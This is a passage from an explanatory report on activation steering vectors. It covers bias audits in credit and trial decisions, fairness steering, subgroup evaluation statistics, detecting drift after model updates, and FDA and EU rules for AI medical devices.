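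For credit scoring, the researchers used 1,000 profiles of loan applicants. Changing the stated gender from male to female lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average probability of "bad credit" by only 0.7 percentage points. Steering gave a bias score of −5.1, or −4.8 when the gender vector was made from other texts. When the researchers left gender out and added first names used almost exclusively by women or by men, the genders differed by 4.3 points. This supports the audit, because the names revealed a dependence on gender that the stated gender had mostly missed.

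The results for criminal trials are harder to interpret. The only evidence in each case was a sentence by the defendant, in either African American or mainstream American English. Positive numbers in the table mean a higher conviction rate for black defendants. The numbers are in percentage points, and those for the vectors are slopes.

| Model | Dialect changed | Race stated | Race vector from dialect texts | Race vector from other texts |
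|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Saul-7B (a legal model) | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

Stating that the defendant was black lowered the conviction rate in all four models, while both vectors raised it. Cyberey and colleagues emphasise that the two vectors agree better than the two changes to the prompt do. This makes the measurement repeatable, but both vectors could still reflect something that accompanies race in the source texts, such as informal writing. The largest score, for Saul-7B, also shrank by three quarters when the other vector was used.

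A straight-line fit can miss that a model changes its decisions when a vector is added but not when it is subtracted, or the reverse. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a test for this in credit decisions that compares how often decisions change when a demographic vector is added and when it is subtracted.

Developers could run such an audit with and without their task vector. A steeper slope with the vector would indicate that the vector makes decisions depend more on race or gender. But the audit cannot replace measuring accuracy for each group, because a model that ignores race may still make more mistakes for one group, for example if that group's X-rays come from older scanners.

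### Reducing bias across tasks

A vector can also be used to reduce a model's dependence on race. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, tried this with TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables and receives labelled rows as its context. One dataset concerns urinary tract infections in small children, and the other, COMPAS, concerns reoffending among defendants in Florida. The researchers measured counterfactual unfairness, which is how much a prediction changes if the person's race changes:

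unfairness = mean over people of |P(x′) − P(x)|,

where x is the person's record and x′ the same record with the other race. In one version, only the entry for race changed. In the other, a language model also revised any entries that it judged race to affect. The difference between TabPFN's activations on x and x′ gave the steering vector. These are the changes in percentage points at the scale the researchers chose:

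| Source of the vector | Infections: unfairness | Infections: accuracy | Reoffending: unfairness | Reoffending: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections, only race changed | −15.4 | −5.5 | −8.9 | −4.3 |
| Reoffending, only race changed | −12.5 | −1.0 | +16.5 | −2.5 |
| Infections, revised records | −2.1 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Reoffending, revised records | −8.8 | 0 | −4.6 | −0.6 |

Unfairness fell in seven of the eight cases, including all four in which the vector came from the other dataset. In the eighth, the vector came from the same dataset, and unfairness fell at small scales and then rose. Anderson and colleagues suspect that this vector failed because altering the records did not change other entries that correlate with race.

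They suggest that TabPFN represents race similarly in both tasks. The evidence for this is incomplete because they did not compare their vectors with random ones, and many vectors, if strong enough, might make a model respond less to everything in a record. Oddly, with revised records, the reoffending vector also reduced unfairness on the infection data four times as much as the infection vector did.

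Lower counterfactual unfairness doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. A model that gave everyone the same score would be perfectly fair by this measure but useless for prediction. Before steering, sensitivities or false-alarm rates differed between racial groups by up to 17 points on infections and 32 on reoffending, but the study doesn't report these differences after steering.

### What to measure in each group

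Developers should choose the groups before they see any results. If they compare 20 groups that don't really differ, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one apparent difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. They should include combinations where they have reason to expect worse performance, such as older women examined with a portable scanner.

For each group, evaluators should report calibration as well as sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the system will use. Scores are well calibrated if they match how often the disease occurs, so that about 30% of patients with scores near 0.3 are ill. Adjusting the threshold can compensate for a vector that raises every score, but it doesn't change the scores themselves, so anyone who reads them as probabilities may still overestimate the risk.

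Finding uneven performance requires measuring both each group's final performance and its change from the unsteered model. Suppose the unsteered model finds 85% of cases in group A and 75% in group B. One vector raises these figures to 95% and 80%, and another lowers them to 76% and 74%. The second vector nearly closes the gap, but only by making the model worse for both groups. The first improves performance for both groups, but it widens the gap, and the model still misses one case in five in group B.

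### How many cases are enough?

Small groups make all these figures uncertain. If a system finds a share s of n positive cases, the approximate 95% interval for its sensitivity is

s ± 1.96 √[s(1 − s)/n].

With 40 cases and a sensitivity of 90%, the interval is 90% ± 9 points. Halving its width takes four times as many cases, so 160 cases give about ±5 points. The interval for the difference between two groups of 40 cases each is ±13 points, which is too wide to establish a gap of 10 points.

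At a prevalence of 5%, a group needs 3,200 patients to supply 160 cases. If the group makes up a tenth of all patients, a hospital would have to collect data from about 32,000 people, unless it samples more heavily from that group.

Changes from the unsteered model can be easier to measure, because both conditions use the same patients and only those whose result changes affect the estimate. If the steered model detects three more of the 40 cases and still detects all those the unsteered model did, sensitivity rises by 7.5 points, with an interval of roughly ±8 points.

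Published comparisons often fall short of these numbers. Xu and colleagues tested skin images from 52 patients in each group, but only 13 patients per group had malignant lesions, so misclassifying one lesion changes a group's sensitivity by almost 8 points. In randomly chosen examples from the glaucoma data, the largest of three ethnic groups had a share 86 percentage points higher than the smallest. The smallest group's share can then be at most 4.6%, or about 46 of the 1,000 test images if these have the same mix. At 65% accuracy, the interval for 46 images is ±14 points, about as large as the reported gap between ethnic groups.

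### Remedies and their costs

The most obvious remedy is to balance the examples used to compute the vector. In the case with best vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), equal numbers of examples would give a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each group's best vector. This is much better for B but worse for A, and a single vector always involves such a compromise when the groups need different directions.

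Balancing the examples may not remove a gap. GPT-4o showed almost no difference between skin types without examples, but when Xu and colleagues gave it examples with equal malignancy rates for both, it predicted malignancy about 10 points more often for dark-skinned patients. Li and colleagues report smaller average gaps in glaucoma accuracy with their balancing method, but the same results appear under different methods in two of their tables, so it is unclear how much the balancing contributed. When they balanced gender and race together, the examples remained as unbalanced by ethnicity as randomly chosen ones. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) also found that reducing one kind of bias in language models can increase others.

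Separate vectors for each group avoid the compromise, but the benefit depends on how much the groups' vectors differ. In Xue and colleagues' tests, Qwen3's vectors from different languages had cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.96, and performance in German was slightly better with the English vector than with the German one. Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, found a larger benefit from vectors that represent a language rather than a task. These vectors helped Llama 3.1 8B apply English demonstrations to mathematics problems in 12 other languages. Average accuracy was 61.0% without a vector, 65.9% with each language's own vector, 63.6% with the most similar language's vector and 62.4% with random vectors. Judging by the scores, each language had only about 84 test questions, so the results for single languages are much less reliable than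 the average.

A vector that works badly for one group can also be adjusted for that group. In *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) steered a model towards writing joyful film reviews, which worked less well for horror films than for comedies. Moving the horror vector part of the way towards a corrected version helped, but moving it too far made it less effective. To make such adjustments for people, the operator would have to know each person's group when the system runs. People belong to several groups at once, the group information may be missing or wrong, and using it may be unlawful in areas such as lending.

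Separate thresholds raise the same problem but are simpler to set up. In the invented example with four kinds of patient, thresholds of 0.6 for A and 0.35 for B would classify everyone correctly. Separate thresholds cannot help where the model ranks ill and healthy patients badly, and a threshold chosen from few cases is unreliable. Even if error rates are equal across groups, a positive result is less often correct in a group where the disease is rarer.

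Finally, an operator can withhold the vector from a group for which it has not been shown to work. Kirtane and Huang did this for Japanese, where no setting improved accuracy on the validation questions, so their system used the unsteered model. This avoids harm from the vector but also gives up any benefit, and the unsteered model may serve the group badly too. If demonstrations work better for that group, the operator can keep them in the prompt and accept a longer prompt. The choice is harder when a group has too few cases for a reliable test. Withholding the vector until more data arrive may deprive the group of a real improvement, while using it exposes the group to unmeasured errors.

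## How would drift be detected after release?

A stored vector stays the same after release, but the model, the prompts and the users can change. Drift is any such change that makes earlier test results a poor predictor of the system's current behavior. No published study appears to have followed a deployed system with injected vectors over time, so the evidence comes from short experiments on altered models and from general methods for monitoring machine learning.

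### What can change

Suppose a company uses a task vector to make a language model sort customers' messages by department. If the company launches a new product or expands abroad, the messages change. The survey *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) calls this feature drift. The vector may still work. Xue and colleagues' function vectors carried over to other languages even when the prompts contained misleading labels. But in *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025), an optimised steering vector worked best on data similar to its training data.

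The right answers can also change while the messages stay the same, which researchers call concept drift. If the company moves refunds from the billing department to a new team, "billing" becomes the wrong answer for a refund request. The vector still makes the model apply the old rule, and nothing in the model's inputs or outputs looks unusual.

An edit to the prompt template can immediately degrade performance. Function vectors depend on the format of their source prompts, and an edit can also mean that the vector is no longer injected where the answer begins. For example, if a programmer adds a line break after "Department:", the model starts its answer at the line break, but the software may still inject the vector at the colon.

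Finally, the operator may change the model by installing a new version, fine-tuning it, or quantising it (storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory).

### Why a vector belongs to one set of weights

Each entry of a hidden state gets its meaning only from the weights that write and read it. Suppose a hidden state has two entries and the vector (3, 0) selects the antonym task. Swapping the two entries in every weight matrix that writes to or reads from the residual stream would leave the model's answers to every prompt unchanged, but the stored vector would now change the wrong entry. The correct vector would be (0, 3). *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) describes tests of moving vectors between fine-tuned copies of a model after this kind of relabelling.

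Separately trained models can also need very different scales. *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) reports an average hidden-state length of 9.4 halfway through Llama 3.1 8B and 267.1 halfway through Qwen2.5 7B.

Fine-tuning starts from the old weights, so more of a vector's effect may survive. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector per layer for mathematics, then moved the vectors between related models. The table shows the gain in accuracy as a share of the gain from the receiving model's own vectors. A negative number means the transferred vectors lowered the model's accuracy.

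| Vectors moved from → to | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model → instruction-tuned model | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Instruction-tuned model → base model | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base model → mathematics model | 0.36 | 0.32 | no such model |
| Mathematics model → instruction-tuned model | 0.31 | −0.34 | no such model |

After the same kind of update, a vector can keep nearly all of its benefit in one model but only about half in another, and using an old vector in an updated model sometimes does harm.

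Recorded vectors can also still work after a model is fine-tuned. In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), models that had learned a series of new tasks got worse at older ones. Adding the original model's function vector recovered part of the lost performance, on average 7.3 points on HellaSwag, a benchmark that tests whether models can choose plausible continuations. The reported results are for the best of five layers, so a fixed layer would probably do less well.

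Checking that the vector file is unchanged would not show whether the vector still has the same effect. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with edits to model weights. They built a preference for short answers into the weights of five models and then fine-tuned them on general instructions. Three Llama models kept the full effect, but SOLAR 10.7B lost all of it. Its answers averaged 126.5 tokens before steering, 72.1 after steering and 128.2 after fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any of the experiments.

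Quantisation seems less harmful to vectors. In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) built contrastive vectors and more complex steering maps to reduce toxic language in two models with about 2 billion parameters, then used them on 4-bit versions of those models. Remaking the contrastive vectors on the 4-bit models did not significantly reduce toxicity further. The confidence intervals don't rule out that the old vectors and maps leave more toxicity, by up to 14% of what a contrastive vector leaves.

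Storing a model at 4 bits may degrade the model itself more than the vector. Makarov found that it made one of the models clearly more toxic even without steering. In Bhandari and Wade's tests, Mistral 7B's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 54.5% to 36.5% at 4 bits, also without a vector.

The largest comparison of model updates concerns probes, classifiers that read activations instead of changing them. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models to detect, for example, personal information, then tested the probes unchanged after 12 kinds of update to the models. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a probe separates two classes, fell by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of cases after quantisation and in 43 to 54% of cases after fine-tuning with LoRA or a variant.

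Retraining the probes usually recovered almost all of the lost performance, so the information was still there but in a different direction. Duan also repaired the probes without labels by running the same texts through both models and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. An injected vector would need a map from the old activations to the new ones, which Duan did not test.

Similar maps can translate vectors between models. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), translated steering vectors scored 5.6 points lower on average than vectors made in the receiving model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that a sycophancy vector translated from Llama to Qwen had a similar effect in both. A translated vector still needs its own validation.

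### Monitoring in layers

No single measurement detects every kind of drift, so operators need several:

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of fixed, labelled queries after every software change | A changed model, template or injection code | New kinds of input, changed right answers |
| Distribution of live scores | Many changes in inputs or in the model | Errors that leave the distribution as it was |
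| Activation measures | Changes in the hidden state's size or along the vector | Changes in other directions, changed right answers |
| Comparison with demonstrations on some live queries | Answers that no longer match those given with demonstrations | Errors that both methods make |
| Accuracy once true outcomes arrive | Any large loss of accuracy, including from changed right answers | Recent failures, small losses, cases nobody follows up |

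The replay should run both with and without the vector. Suppose accuracy was 60% without the vector and 80% with it, and an update lowers these figures to 50% and 70%. The vector still adds 20 points, so the model itself has got worse, and remaking the vector would probably not help. If accuracy after the update is instead 60% without the vector and 65% with it, the vector has lost most of its effect.

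Operators should not require identical numbers from every replay, because the results can depend on which inputs a computer processes together. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026) reports that regrouping the inputs changed an internal measurement in 163 of 3,683 cases with 16-bit arithmetic and in none of 18,254 cases with 32-bit arithmetic. Operators can measure the normal variation by replaying the unchanged system several times with different groupings.

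If the system writes long answers, the replay set needs to include long answers too. Bhandari and Wade found that steering at the last token left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged at every scale they tried, because the vector acted only once per question. A multiple-choice test of general ability run this way would not reveal a software error that made the vector too strong.

### The population stability index

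For live scores, a common summary is the population stability index. The operator divides the range of scores into bins and calculates

PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q),

where q is a bin's share of the scores during validation and p is its share now. Suppose half the scores used to fall in each of two bins, and the shares are now 70% and 30%. Then

PSI = (0.7 − 0.5) ln(0.7/0.5) + (0.3 − 0.5) ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.067 + 0.102 ≈ 0.17.

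Practitioners often treat index values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a large change, but these limits don't account for the number of scores. With ten bins and a large validation set, chance alone produces an average index of about 9/n for n new scores, which is 0.18 for 50 scores and 0.009 for 1,000. If the score compares "Yes" with "No", the operator should also track the total probability of the two words.

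Accuracy can fall while the index stays stable, because the index depends only on how many cases receive each score, not on which cases they are. For example, a system might flag 500 of 1,000 patients as ill. At first, 450 of the flagged patients and 50 of the others are ill, so the system is right in 900 cases. A year later, it still flags 500 of 1,000 patients, but only 350 of them are ill, along with 150 of the others. The index for these two bins is zero because the shares of flagged and unflagged patients haven't changed. The number of ill patients is also the same, but accuracy has fallen from 90% to 70%.

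The index can also rise when nothing is wrong. A winter outbreak of pneumonia should produce more high scores.

### Signals from activations, demonstrations and outcomes

An operator who can inject a vector can also measure the hidden state h just before injection. One useful number is the query's projection on the vector,

s = (h · v) / ‖v‖,

which shows how far the hidden state already lies in the vector's direction. If its distribution shifts, the inputs, the template or the model may have changed. But for v = (1, 0), the hidden states (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have a projection of 3, so a large change at right angles to the vector goes unnoticed. Tracking the length of h as well would show whether the vector has become relatively weaker or stronger, though it would not separate these two states either.

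After a model update, developers can remake the vector from its original examples and compare it with the old one. Jiang and colleagues did this during fine-tuning and found that task performance usually fell as the cosine similarity between old and new function vectors fell, and recovered as it rose. For HellaSwag in one series of training tasks, the R² between similarity and performance was 0.873. But high similarity does not guarantee good performance. In Bhandari and Wade's study, the sentiment and answer-length vectors remade at 4 bits had similarities of at least 0.945 to the originals, even though Mistral had become much worse at mathematics.

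The distance d from Kwon and colleagues could serve as another check that needs no labels. An operator could run 1% of live queries a second time, with the original examples instead of the vector, and track d between the two sets of answers. This would show whether the vector still has the same effect as the examples. It could not detect the refund problem, because the model would also send refunds to billing when given the original examples.

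Detecting this kind of error requires true outcomes, which may arrive late. If accuracy is about 90%, 100 outcomes give a 95% interval of ±6 points, and 900 give ±2. A clinic with few cases may therefore need many months to notice a five-point fall, and longer to find one within a subgroup. Outcome data can also be incomplete in a misleading way. For example, if doctors examine only the patients the system flags, nobody will count the cases it misses.

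### Alerts, rollback and revalidation

Operators should set alert limits based on how much each measure normally varies, and decide beforehand who responds to an alert. False alarms add up when many hospitals each run a weekly test, just as they do across subgroups. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) describes a simulated system in which a separate software monitor tests each site's outputs. Testing sites separately helps operators find the cause, because an alarm at one hospital suggests a local change such as a new scanner, while alarms at every hospital suggest a change in the model.

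The record stored with a vector should also list the weights' precision, the tokeniser, the prompt template, the scale and the decision threshold, all under one version number. The software can then reject the vector if anything differs from the validated version. Developers should also keep the examples that produced the vector in case they need to make a new one.

The safest response to a bad update is to restore the complete previous version. If that is impossible, the operator can replace the vector with examples in the prompt. Using examples also helps when the right answers change, because someone can correct the examples in minutes.

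But the operator also has to test this fallback after every model update. After Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on a series of classification tasks, its HellaSwag score fell from 57.9 to 47.4 without examples and from 59.0 to 24.2 with five examples in the prompt.

How much to retest depends on the change. Duan recommends revalidating by default after any fine-tuning and doing spot checks after quantisation. Glass and colleagues also recommend revalidating steered behaviour after further training. Since quantisation can damage the unsteered model, the spot checks should include the replay set. Remaking the vector or changing the layer, scale or threshold again requires fresh test data.

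### Rules for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with their application for a device, so they can make the planned changes without a new application for each one. The FDA's final guidance on these plans for devices that use AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that the guidance is not binding and that the device must remain safe and effective after such a change.

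The FDA has said less about monitoring after release. In January 2025, it published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use, and MedTech Dive reports that it plans to finalize it. AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). In August, the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to regulate devices with generative AI, including how to monitor them.

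The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on their devices after sale. The AI Act of 2024 also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor performance throughout a system's lifetime. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's summary, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by sector-specific safety laws, such as medical devices. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* explains that the European Commission may also limit the AI Act's requirements where those laws already contain similar ones.

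Neither the FDA's summary of its guidance nor the AI Act mentions activation vectors. The Act's 2024 text defines a substantial modification as an unplanned change, made by any technique, that affects a system's compliance or alters its intended purpose, so a new vector could qualify even if every weight stays the same. In the United States, no official statement appears to settle whether a change control plan can cover replacing a vector, so a manufacturer that expects to replace one would need to ask the FDA before submitting its plan.
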